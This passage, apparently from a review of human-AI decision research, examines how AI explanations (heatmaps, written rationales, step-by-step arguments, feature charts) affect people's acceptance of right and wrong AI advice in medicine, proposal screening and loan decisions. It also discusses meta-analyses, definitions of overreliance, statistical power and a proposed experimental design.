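In the first experiment, 623 lay people judged whether 12 photographs showed a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. The AI was right on ten of the 12. One group saw its prediction and a confidence score. The others also saw a heatmap of the areas that influenced the prediction, similar pictures with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from people's unaided answers to their assisted ones.

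| Display | All photographs | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With heatmap | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar pictures | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Displays that raised accuracy more when the AI was right also lowered it more when the AI was wrong. There were only two possible answers, so accepting right advice always gave a correct answer and accepting wrong advice always gave an incorrect one. Compared with showing the prediction and confidence score, the written explanation increased acceptance of right advice by 4.8 percentage points and of wrong advice by 6.5. It therefore raised accuracy by making people follow the AI more often, and would lower accuracy if the AI were right in fewer than 58% of cases. The extra harm from wrong advice was statistically significant (p =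 0.035), but the differences in overall accuracy between the displays were not.

Lay people also had trouble judging the quality of the written explanations. Three dermatologists rated every explanation for correctness and for how much it could support a diagnosis. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, people did about 12 points better with written explanations than with heatmaps, and 9 points better than with similar pictures. In one case, the AI mistook an irregular but harmless mole for melanoma, and the written explanation was that its two halves did not match. This was plausible from the photograph, but a reader without training could not know that harmless moles can look like this too. Xu and colleagues note that their instructions to the language model may have encouraged a confident tone.

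Most of the improvement in accuracy came from recognising harmless moles. Average accuracy counts a missed melanoma the same as a false alarm, although a missed melanoma is usually far worse for the patient.

In the second experiment, 153 primary care doctors did a harder task, looking at photographs of skin diseases and typing in up to three possible diagnoses. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. With AI, this rose by 21.5 percentage points but stayed far below the AI's own accuracy of about 79%. Wrong advice had almost no effect on accuracy with any of the displays, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the doctors' expertise.

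A simpler explanation is that the doctors had little accuracy to lose. Suppose two people each accept half of the AI's wrong advice, regardless of whether they would have been right alone. If one is right 70% of the time without AI, wrong advice lowers her accuracy by 35 points, to 35%. If the other is right only 12% of the time, it lowers his by 6 points, to 6%, even though he is equally overreliant. To test for resilience, researchers would need to know how often the doctors adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis, which they cannot work out from accuracy alone.

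The doctors were also cautious with much of the right advice. Assuming their accuracy stayed at about 11% when the advice was wrong, they put the right diagnosis first in only about 38% of the cases where the AI gave it. They may have listed the AI's diagnosis second or third, since the share of cases with the right diagnosis anywhere among their three diagnoses rose from 16.1% to 59.6%.

A fairer test of expertise compares the doctors with 320 medical students who did the same task. The students relied on the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. They were also more likely to be what Xu and colleagues call deferential, meaning they were right only when the AI was right. But this label partly measures skill. Someone who ignores the AI and is right 11.5% of the time will get two given cases both wrong 78% of the time, and could then count as deferential. The same problem affects the finding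 that deferential people performed worse before they saw any AI advice.

Other research gives mixed support for the idea that expertise protects people from bad advice. Nagendran and colleagues cite a study in which only 10% of 50 general practitioners disagreed with wrong AI advice on a skin problem. They also cite a radiology study in which specialists were considerably better than other doctors at rejecting poor advice, but still sometimes followed it.

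Written explanations helped the doctors less than they helped lay people. Doctors' accuracy rose by 17.7 points with written explanations and by 25.8 with only the prediction and confidence score. Zewe writes in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT news report, that clinicians performed best without an explanation. Their average was highest without one, but the preprint gives p = 0.268 for the difference, so it could easily be due to chance. The written explanations did have one detectable benefit, a stronger correlation between doctors' confidence and their accuracy (0.49, compared with 0.08 without any AI). Doctors whose confidence better reflects their accuracy can better judge when to ask a specialist.

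### Seeing the AI's answer first

In both dermatology experiments, half of the participants diagnosed each case alone and then saw the AI's answer. The other half saw the AI's answer from the start and then reconsidered their diagnosis with it hidden. After both steps, accuracy did not detectably differ between the two orders for either lay people or doctors.

Xu and colleagues classed a larger share of people as deferential when the AI came first. Among lay people the share rose by 8.4 percentage points on average, which could be due to chance. Among doctors, the largest rise was 19 points, in the group given written explanations. The researchers call this clear evidence for having clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. But the final accuracy results show no advantage for that order, and the measure of deference has the weakness described above.

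Doctors who see the AI's answer late may ignore good advice. The radiology study discussed next cites earlier research in which diagnostic suggestions improved doctors' accuracy when given before the doctors had formed a hypothesis, but did little afterwards. Both findings would follow if people simply give advice more weight when it comes first. In that case, the better order depends on how often the AI is right and whether the doctor knows enough to form a useful first opinion.

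### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested longer explanations on 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan, and typed the diagnosis in their own words. The cases came from a series of puzzles published by the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

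A control group of 24 worked without AI. The other three groups received advice from GPT-4, each in a different format. The first group got a short answer that named one diagnosis with little or no explanation. The second got a differential diagnosis, a list of the five most likely diseases with a brief comment on each. The third got a step-by-step argument for a single diagnosis.

Radiologists who read the step-by-step argument were right 12.2 percentage points more often than the control group, 7.2 points more often than those given the short answer (95% interval 0.3 to 14.2), and 9.7 points more often than those given the list (3.2 to 16.3). Neither the short answer nor the list detectably improved accuracy over working without AI.

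This is some of the best evidence against brevity from any experiment with professionals. The step-by-step text averaged 189 words and the short answer 63. The experiment compares a short explanation with a long one fairly directly, because the short answer often included some reasons. For example, for a woman with a mass in one eye and tumours in her liver, the short answer was a two-sentence summary of the scans and a diagnosis of metastatic cancer, possibly from a melanoma in the eye.

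But length alone can't explain the result. The list was the longest format, at 209 words, and the radiologists who read it did worst of the three groups with AI. The formats also differed in how often the AI was right, because asking GPT-4 for its reasoning changed some of its answers. The ranges in the table cover both cases where the AI's explanation was right and cases where it was wrong.

| Format | AI's diagnosis right | Right diagnosis followed | Wrong diagnosis followed |
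|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 15 of 20 cases | 81% to 90% | 25% to 31% |
| List of five (first item) | 13 of 20 cases | 75% to 88% | 63% to 80% |
| Step by step | 16 of 20 cases | 91% to 94% | 30% |

The AI's higher accuracy could account for part of the gain. Suppose radiologists accept 90% of right advice, and find the right diagnosis themselves in a quarter of the cases where the advice is wrong. Each additional point of AI accuracy then adds 0.65 points to theirs. The AI was 5 points more accurate with the step-by-step format than with the short answer, which would explain about 3 of the 7 points. It was 15 points more accurate than the first item on the list, which would explain nearly all of the 9.7. (The list did contain the right diagnosis somewhere in 16 of the 20 cases, so an attentive reader could have recovered some of that loss.)

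The researchers checked for this problem in two ways. In a statistical model that adjusted for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were right, the step-by-step format still did better than the short answer and the list. When they looked only at cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, they found no significant benefit from the step-by-step format. Accuracy in those cases was 94% with the step-by-step argument, 96% with the list and apparently 90% with the short answer. The published percentages are consistent with only eight of the 20 cases remaining. Scores this high suggest that the AI was right in most of them, which left few errors to catch.

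Spitzer and colleagues believe that step-by-step reasoning helped because it let radiologists judge whether the AI was right. The last column of the table supports this only when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the list. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the step-by-step argument as with the short answer. They did better than the short-answer group because they received more correct advice and followed it slightly more often. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that a longer argument helps radiologists detect errors, although it didn't make them accept more errors either. Lay people in the dermatology study, by contrast, accepted more wrong advice when it came with prose.

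Specialist knowledge could explain the difference. The radiologists could check each step against the scan and their knowledge of the disease, which is the kind of verification Fok and Weld argue is necessary. But the two experiments also differed in the cases, the wording and the length of the text, so we can't tell from them whether expertise was the reason.

### Why the list of alternatives did badly

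The doctors followed the first disease on the list in most of the cases where it was wrong. This is surprising because doctors use lists of alternatives themselves, in differential diagnosis, to avoid settling on an answer too soon. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diseases looks complete and so discourages people from thinking of others. They cite older research in which people using fault trees, which are diagrams of the possible causes of a failure, overlooked causes that the diagram left out.

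The example of the woman with the mass in her eye illustrates this. The list that Spitzer and colleagues show began with metastatic carcinoma, described as the best fit, and gave reasons against four other diseases. The right diagnosis, a melanoma of the eye, was not on the list, so a doctor who carefully checked all five comments would have found no argument for it.

The explanations in Cohen and colleagues' law-school experiment also covered several options, but the right answer was always among them, which is not guaranteed in radiology.

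The evidence for the step-by-step format itself is moderately strong at best. Each group had only 23 to 30 radiologists, and the advantage over the short answer was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for their experience and other characteristics (p = 0.081). Another adjustment, for decision time and the length of both the AI's text and the radiologists' answers, reduced the advantage to 2.5 points. That figure is hard to interpret because the formats differed so much in length that a statistical model can hardly separate the effect of format from the effect of length.

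### Screening proposals at MIT Solve

Many professional judgements, unlike medical diagnoses, have no right answer. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues ran a field experiment with MIT Solve, which funds social-purpose projects. They asked 72 experts and 156 community screeners to evaluate 48 proposals submitted to a global health competition. For each proposal, the screener decided whether it met the minimum standard for the next round.

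Screeners did some evaluations without AI. In others, GPT-4 recommended passing or failing the proposal and named any criteria the proposal failed, with or without a written rationale. Screeners could settle the objective criteria from facts, while the subjective criteria called for an opinion about quality.

Screeners were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a proposal when they had AI advice, or about four more rejections across 48 proposals. Adding a rationale made no detectable difference when the AI recommended passing a proposal or failing it on objective criteria. But when the AI recommended failing a proposal on subjective criteria, screeners followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often if it came with a rationale.

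This fits the idea that people use prose differently depending on whether they can check it. If the AI's stated reason for failing a proposal is that it lacks a working prototype, the screener can look for one in the application, with or without a rationale. If the reason is that the idea isn't innovative enough, the screener can't look that up and may be persuaded by a fluent argument. The screeners' mouse movements weakly support this. Those who clicked more on the AI's objective reasons for failure overrode them more often, especially when they saw a rationale, but they may have looked more closely because they already doubted the advice.

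Expertise made no difference to these effects. But Lane and colleagues classed people as experts if they were MIT Solve employees, sponsors or reviewers. Such people know how the competition works, but they may know no more about health care than the community screeners do.

The experiment measures how much screeners relied on the AI but can't show whether they relied on it too much, because nobody knows which of the 48 proposals deserved to advance. Lane and colleagues interpret the 12-point difference as a sign that people sometimes accept the AI's narratives uncritically. That is plausible, but the difference could also arise if the rationales taught screeners something useful about the proposals.

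### How little evidence comes from live decisions

The MIT Solve experiment was closer to ordinary work than any of the medical experiments above because it used real submissions and the competition's own criteria. None of the medical experiments involved a decision about a patient who was then treated. Nagendran and colleagues note that few studies of AI explanations have tested clinicians, and even fewer have done so in realistic settings. The radiology team leaves field experiments to future research.

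Such experiments are difficult partly because a system good enough to deploy rarely makes errors. The test of brevity requires 385 decisions on wrong advice for each display. If a deployed AI is wrong in 5% of cases, researchers would need 7,700 decisions per display to collect that many, and would have to establish afterwards which recommendations had been wrong. They also can't ethically give doctors dangerous advice about real patients to see who follows it.

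Vignettes could overstate how much professionals defer to AI, because they remove much of what professionals would normally use to challenge it. The primary care doctors in the dermatology study saw a photograph but could not touch the skin or ask how long the rash had been there. Intensive-care doctors normally watch how a patient responds to one dose before choosing the next, and can ask a colleague. Repetition may also increase deference. Doctors in the dosing vignettes spent about 80 seconds on each patient, compared with more than five minutes per scenario in the simulation suite. Nagendran and colleagues suspect that a series of demanding decisions led some of them to adopt a simple rule about whether to use the explanation.

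Vignettes could also understate deference. Participants know that researchers are studying their decisions, and they often see many errors in a short time. According to the checking account, people have less reason to check when errors are rare. A doctor who has seen an AI give good advice for months may therefore stop checking it, and a session of 12 or 20 cases can't reveal this.

The experiment also lacked the time pressure of a busy department, because the radiologists could take as long as they liked over each patient. In practice, a doctor might read a 63-word explanation but skip a 189-word one, or read only its conclusion. A step-by-step argument could then lose the advantage it had in the experiment, even if every sentence in it is useful to someone who reads it.

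## Pooled results and the limits of the study designs

Many of the experiments on explanations are too small to be conclusive on their own. A meta-analysis combines their results by converting them to a common scale. The usual scale is Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual scores (the standard deviation), with a correction for small samples. In many of these experiments, participants' accuracy has a standard deviation of roughly 10 percentage points, so g = 0.1 corresponds to about one percentage point of accuracy.

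### Average effects on accuracy

Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, pooled 11 comparisons between people who saw an explanation and people who saw only the AI's recommendation, with about 1,000 participants in total. On average, explanations raised accuracy by 0.07 standard deviations (95% interval −0.15 to 0.30). That is a gain of less than one point, and the interval runs from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 3. The results varied between experiments by more than chance would explain. In a new experiment, the team would expect a true effect between −0.59 and 0.74 standard deviations, or between a loss of 6 points and a gain of 7. Two of the 11 comparisons tested confidence scores, which the team counted as explanations.

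*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), a newer and larger meta-analysis, found a similar average. Among 7,706 participants, the gain from adding explanations to bare recommendations was 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16). It was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, for example because they excluded participants after assigning them to groups, and 0.11 in studies with some concerns. In studies with a low risk of bias it was 0.05, which could be due to chance. Without the high-risk studies, the average fell to 0.07 (−0.01 to 0.15). Haag still concludes that explanations improve performance slightly, but the results of the better studies are also consistent with no effect. The two meta-analyses share some experiments, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

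Both analyses pool results for accuracy, not for how often people accepted right and wrong advice. An average effect near zero could therefore mean that explanations do nothing, or that they make people defer to the AI, and the gains when it is right cancel out the losses when it is wrong.

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments to test for complementary performance, meaning that a person and an AI together do better than either alone. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person and the AI (g = −0.23, interval −0.39 to −0.07). When the AI was better alone, the team did worse than the AI (g = −0.54), but when the person was better alone, the team did better than both (g = 0.46).

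One experiment in their data shows this pattern. It used the same interface for two tasks, and the AI was right 73% of the time on both. On fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, and people working with the AI were right 69% of the time. On photographs of birds, the figures were 81% and 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, which fits the earlier results on easy and hard biographies.

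Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a detectable difference to the performance of human–AI teams, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers give both less attention. This advice goes further than the evidence, because the results varied greatly between experiments and the effect of an explanation may depend on other factors, such as the type of AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect this themselves but had too few studies to test it.

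### Focused explanations in the pooled data

None of these analyses separates focused from full explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues recorded only whether people saw an explanation. Haag compared feature importance, counterfactuals and similar examples, and found no significant difference between them. But in that comparison, a feature-importance chart with two bars counts as the same type as one with eleven.

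One experiment in the 2022 meta-analysis data comes closer. Carton and colleagues (2020) asked people whether online comments were toxic. A full explanation highlighted everything a model had marked as toxic, and a partial one highlighted only the most toxic passage. A third display highlighted single words chosen by a simpler model. Eighty participants saw each type of explanation.

| Display | Accuracy |
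|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 52.5% |
| Full highlighting | 52.4% |
| Most toxic passage only | 52.6% |
| Single words | 51.8% |

The published standard deviations give a margin of error of about 2.4 points either way on the difference between full and partial highlighting, so a large average effect is unlikely. But people may have been unable to use any highlight on this task, since those without AI scored only 54.4%. The explanations also tended to make people miss more toxic comments but wrongly flag fewer harmless ones, which partly offset each other in the average.

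The same meta-analysis includes two tests of short Anchor rules against a bare recommendation, with 50 people per group. With the rules, accuracy fell from 63.9% to 60.0% when people predicted reoffending and rose from 70% to 73% when they predicted income. Only the fall was statistically significant. The researchers who ran these tests suspected information overload, which would mean that even a short rule can be too much to read.

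### Safety in medical imaging

Some reviews count results instead of averaging them. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Eleven considered safety, meaning whether explanations stop clinicians from uncritically accepting wrong advice, and six of those tested it.

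| Outcome | Studies that measured it directly | Studies that reported a benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 |
| Decisions | 34 | 23 |
| Usefulness in practice | 22 | 20 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 |

Both studies that found a safety benefit used explanations meant to slow clinicians down. One showed 10 clinicians evidence for and against a diagnosis, and the other showed 16 clinicians similar past cases instead of a heatmap. Of the remaining four studies, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results.

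In one of the two studies that found harm, a breast-cancer experiment with 28 clinicians, diagnoses became less accurate as the display went from the AI's advice alone to marking the tumour's location and then to a more detailed marking with a confidence score. The extra detail also made the display harder to understand, but did not change trust. This is evidence against adding detail, but the experiment did not compare a short and a long list of the same features. The other study reported that 10 clinicians followed the AI 86% of the time, even on cases the researchers had deliberately made it get wrong. The high rate alone does not show that the explanations caused the clinicians to follow the AI.

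The counts for the other outcomes probably make explanations look better than they are. Ud Din and colleagues list 23 studies with better decisions, including one in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% without AI to 87.7% with the AI's prediction, then to 88.5% with a heatmap. The prediction produced most of this gain, and the heatmap's share could be due to chance. Surgeons also changed some decisions after seeing the heatmap, and 31% of those became wrong. The studies were small, with a median of 10 clinicians, and the reviewers rated about 60% of them at high risk of bias.

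Two larger studies are less encouraging. In an emergency department, 45 physicians saw heatmaps while reading chest X-rays in their normal work and did not change their diagnoses. In an experiment with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, neither heatmaps nor heatmaps with numerical details reduced overreliance. Ud Din and colleagues left that experiment out of their counts because its researchers had made the explanations by hand.

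The reviewers see more promise in similar examples and counterfactuals than in heatmaps. Their best evidence is an experiment with 118 people, in which counterfactuals scored higher than two kinds of heatmap on understanding, trust and satisfaction. But the participants were not experts, and none of those outcomes measures whether people would reject a wrong diagnosis.

### How few wrong recommendations each study contains

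Suppose 50 people per group each judge 20 cases with an AI that is right 80% of the time. Each person sees four wrong recommendations, so each group makes 200 decisions on wrong advice. If people accept about half of it, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two groups is

1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 200) = 0.098

or about 10 points either way. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference, researchers replace 1.96 with 2.8, which gives a true difference of 14 points.

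This treats all 200 decisions as independent, but a trusting person may accept all four wrong recommendations and a sceptical person may reject all four. If the correlation between one person's answers is 0.2, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6.

| Decisions on wrong advice per group | Margin of error | Difference detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 200, independent | 10 points | 14 points |
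| 200, with a correlation of 0.2 | 12 points | 18 points |
| 500, independent (AI wrong half the time) | 6 points | 9 points |
| 1,570, independent | 3.5 points | 5 points |

Many plausible effects are smaller than 14 points. In the experiments described earlier, written explanations raised acceptance of wrong advice by 6.5 points among lay people judging moles and by 9 points among tutors. A study with 200 independent decisions per group would detect a true rise of 6.5 points only about a quarter of the time. A finding of "no significant effect on overreliance" from a study of this size is therefore weak evidence that there is no effect.

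Small studies also exaggerate the effects they do detect. With a margin of error of 10 points, an observed difference must be at least 10 points to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 6.5 points, every significant estimate in the right direction overstates it by at least half. This is a reason to be cautious about the most encouraging results for focused explanations, such as the 13-point fall in overreliance when Lai and colleagues greyed out irrelevant words for groups of about 40 people.

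Making the AI wrong half the time gives more data on how people respond to wrong advice, but participants who notice the frequent errors may check the AI's advice more than they would at work.

A study that tests only a few different errors gives an imprecise estimate, however many people it recruits. Suppose an explanation lowers acceptance of some errors and raises it for others, and its effect has a standard deviation of 15 points across errors. Then an average over four errors has a standard error of 15/√4 = 7.5 points, even with thousands of participants. With 40 errors it would be 2.4 points. Meta-analyses can have the same weakness. Vaccaro and colleagues weighted results by how much they varied between participants, and acknowledge that this does not account for whether a study used 500 images or 15.

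### Long series of cases

Giving each person more cases would provide more decisions in which the AI's advice is wrong, but people may get tired and stop checking the advice. In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues list earlier experiments with 20 to 50 cases per person and suspect that such long series inflate overreliance.

To test this, the researchers asked 47 people to identify professions from 50 biographies. They divided the biographies into ten blocks of five, with one wrong AI prediction in each block, to track overreliance over time. Some participants completed all the blocks in one session, while others received one block at a time on their phones, at least an hour apart. About half of the participants saw LIME highlights.

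Overreliance rose during the series. For people who worked in one session, the team's statistical model implies that it rose by about 13 points from the first block to the last. Among people without highlights, agreement with the AI across all biographies rose by about 11 points. Because four fifths of the AI's predictions were correct, these figures together imply that acceptance of correct advice also rose by roughly 10 points. People seem to have become more deferential rather than worse at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. They also spent less and less time on each biography.

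If tiredness was the cause, shorter sessions should have prevented this, but there was no clear difference between the two arrangements. Among people with short sessions, overreliance rose when they saw highlights and fell slightly when they did not. The team had expected the opposite, because rested people should have examined the highlights more carefully. With about 12 people in each of the four groups, the pattern may well be noise.

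Zhang and colleagues consider the cause unclear. Participants may have become complacent because the study was long, or they may have come to trust the AI with experience, which would also happen at work. The short sessions may not have been restful, since participants complained about how many there were.

Fatigue matters especially in comparisons of short and long explanations. Reading eleven bars is manageable for the first loan file but tedious by the fortieth, so a focused explanation could look no better than a full one early in a series but clearly better later. An average over all the files would hide this change.

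### The same decisions under different measures

Studies also differ in how they define overreliance. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies and found three definitions of appropriate reliance. Ten studies used what the reviewers call the traditional view, judging reliance only by whether people ended up following right advice and rejecting wrong advice. Ten used the appropriateness view, counting only cases where the person's first answer differed from the advice. The other two used the dominance view, sorting cases by whether the AI's influence helped or harmed the person.

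These definitions can rank the same people differently. Suppose two loan officers each receive wrong advice on 20 files, and both keep any wrong first answer that the AI supports.

| | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|
| Right first answers | 14 | 18 |
| Right first answers abandoned after the advice | 5 | 8 |
| Wrong final answers | 11 | 10 |
| Overreliance, traditional view | 11/20 = 55% | 10/20 = 50% |
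| Right first answers abandoned, appropriateness view | 5/14 = 36% | 8/18 = 44% |

Officer A over-relies on the AI more often by the traditional measure, but officer B does by the appropriateness measure, because B started with more right answers and gave up a larger share of them. The traditional measure is more useful to a bank that wants to know how many errors get through, while the appropriateness measure shows more directly how the advice changed the officers' minds.

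Correcting a wrong first answer after receiving right advice counts as correct AI reliance under the appropriateness view, but as "beneficial over-reliance" under the dominance view. Anyone comparing overreliance figures from two papers therefore has to check what each one counted. Plain accuracy was the most common measure, reported in 16 of the 22 studies.

### Stated trust and actual decisions

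Twenty of the 22 studies also used questionnaires, most often about confidence and trust. Raees and Papangelis argue that such ratings cannot replace measures of behaviour. A person may trust an AI because it usually agrees with them, whether or not it is right, or distrust it but still have to use it.

Trust ratings are somewhat informative, but the correlation of 0.43 between trust and following advice in *Show me the evidence* accounts for only about 18% of the differences between people. Discernment depends on which recommendations someone follows, and even a perfect measure of general trust would predict only how often they follow the AI.

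Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood the AI's output. A developer who chose between displays by asking users which was clearest or most trustworthy could therefore pick the one that leads them to accept more errors.

### An experiment to compare focused and full explanations

A better experiment would give everyone the same loan files and AI recommendations, and vary only the display. The AI's two most important features would be the same in every explanation, so the choice of features could not affect the result. The file itself would still show all eleven facts about the applicant.

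| Display | Two key features | Other nine features |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | No bars | No bars |
| Full chart | Ordinary bars | Ordinary bars |
| Emphasis | Coloured bars | Grey bars |
| Folded chart | Coloured bars | Grey bars that open with one click |
| Deletion | Coloured bars | No bars |

Comparing the full chart with the emphasis display would show the effect of guiding people's attention without removing anything. The folded chart gives people less to read but lets them open the hidden bars. Comparing it with a chart that deletes those bars would show the effect of removing content, provided that enough people open the folded ones. The researchers should record how many do.

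As in the test of brevity for written explanations, some of the AI's errors should come from a mistake visible in the two key features, such as credit use of 78% when the bank's records show 18%. Others should come from a mistake in the other nine features, such as the clerk entering 11 loans instead of one.

Researchers should report acceptance of right and wrong advice separately, and split the results for wrong advice by where the mistake was. They should draw the errors at random from a large collection, pay participants for correct decisions, and report how acceptance changes over the series of decisions. Asking participants for a first answer can influence them, so researchers could instead estimate unaided judgements from a separate group without AI, as *Beyond AI advice* did.

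To limit fatigue, each person might judge 20 files, with two errors of each kind. Detecting a fall in acceptance from 50% to 40% would take 385 decisions per display for each kind of error if answers were independent, or about 460 if one person's two answers have a correlation of 0.2. That means about 230 people per display and 1,150 for all five, plus the group without AI. Correcting for several comparisons would require more people.

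Few researchers could recruit that many loan officers or doctors. A study with professionals could compare only the emphasis and deletion displays, and would then need about 460 people. It would need even fewer if each person used both displays on different files, in random order, although what people learned from the first display might affect how they used the second.
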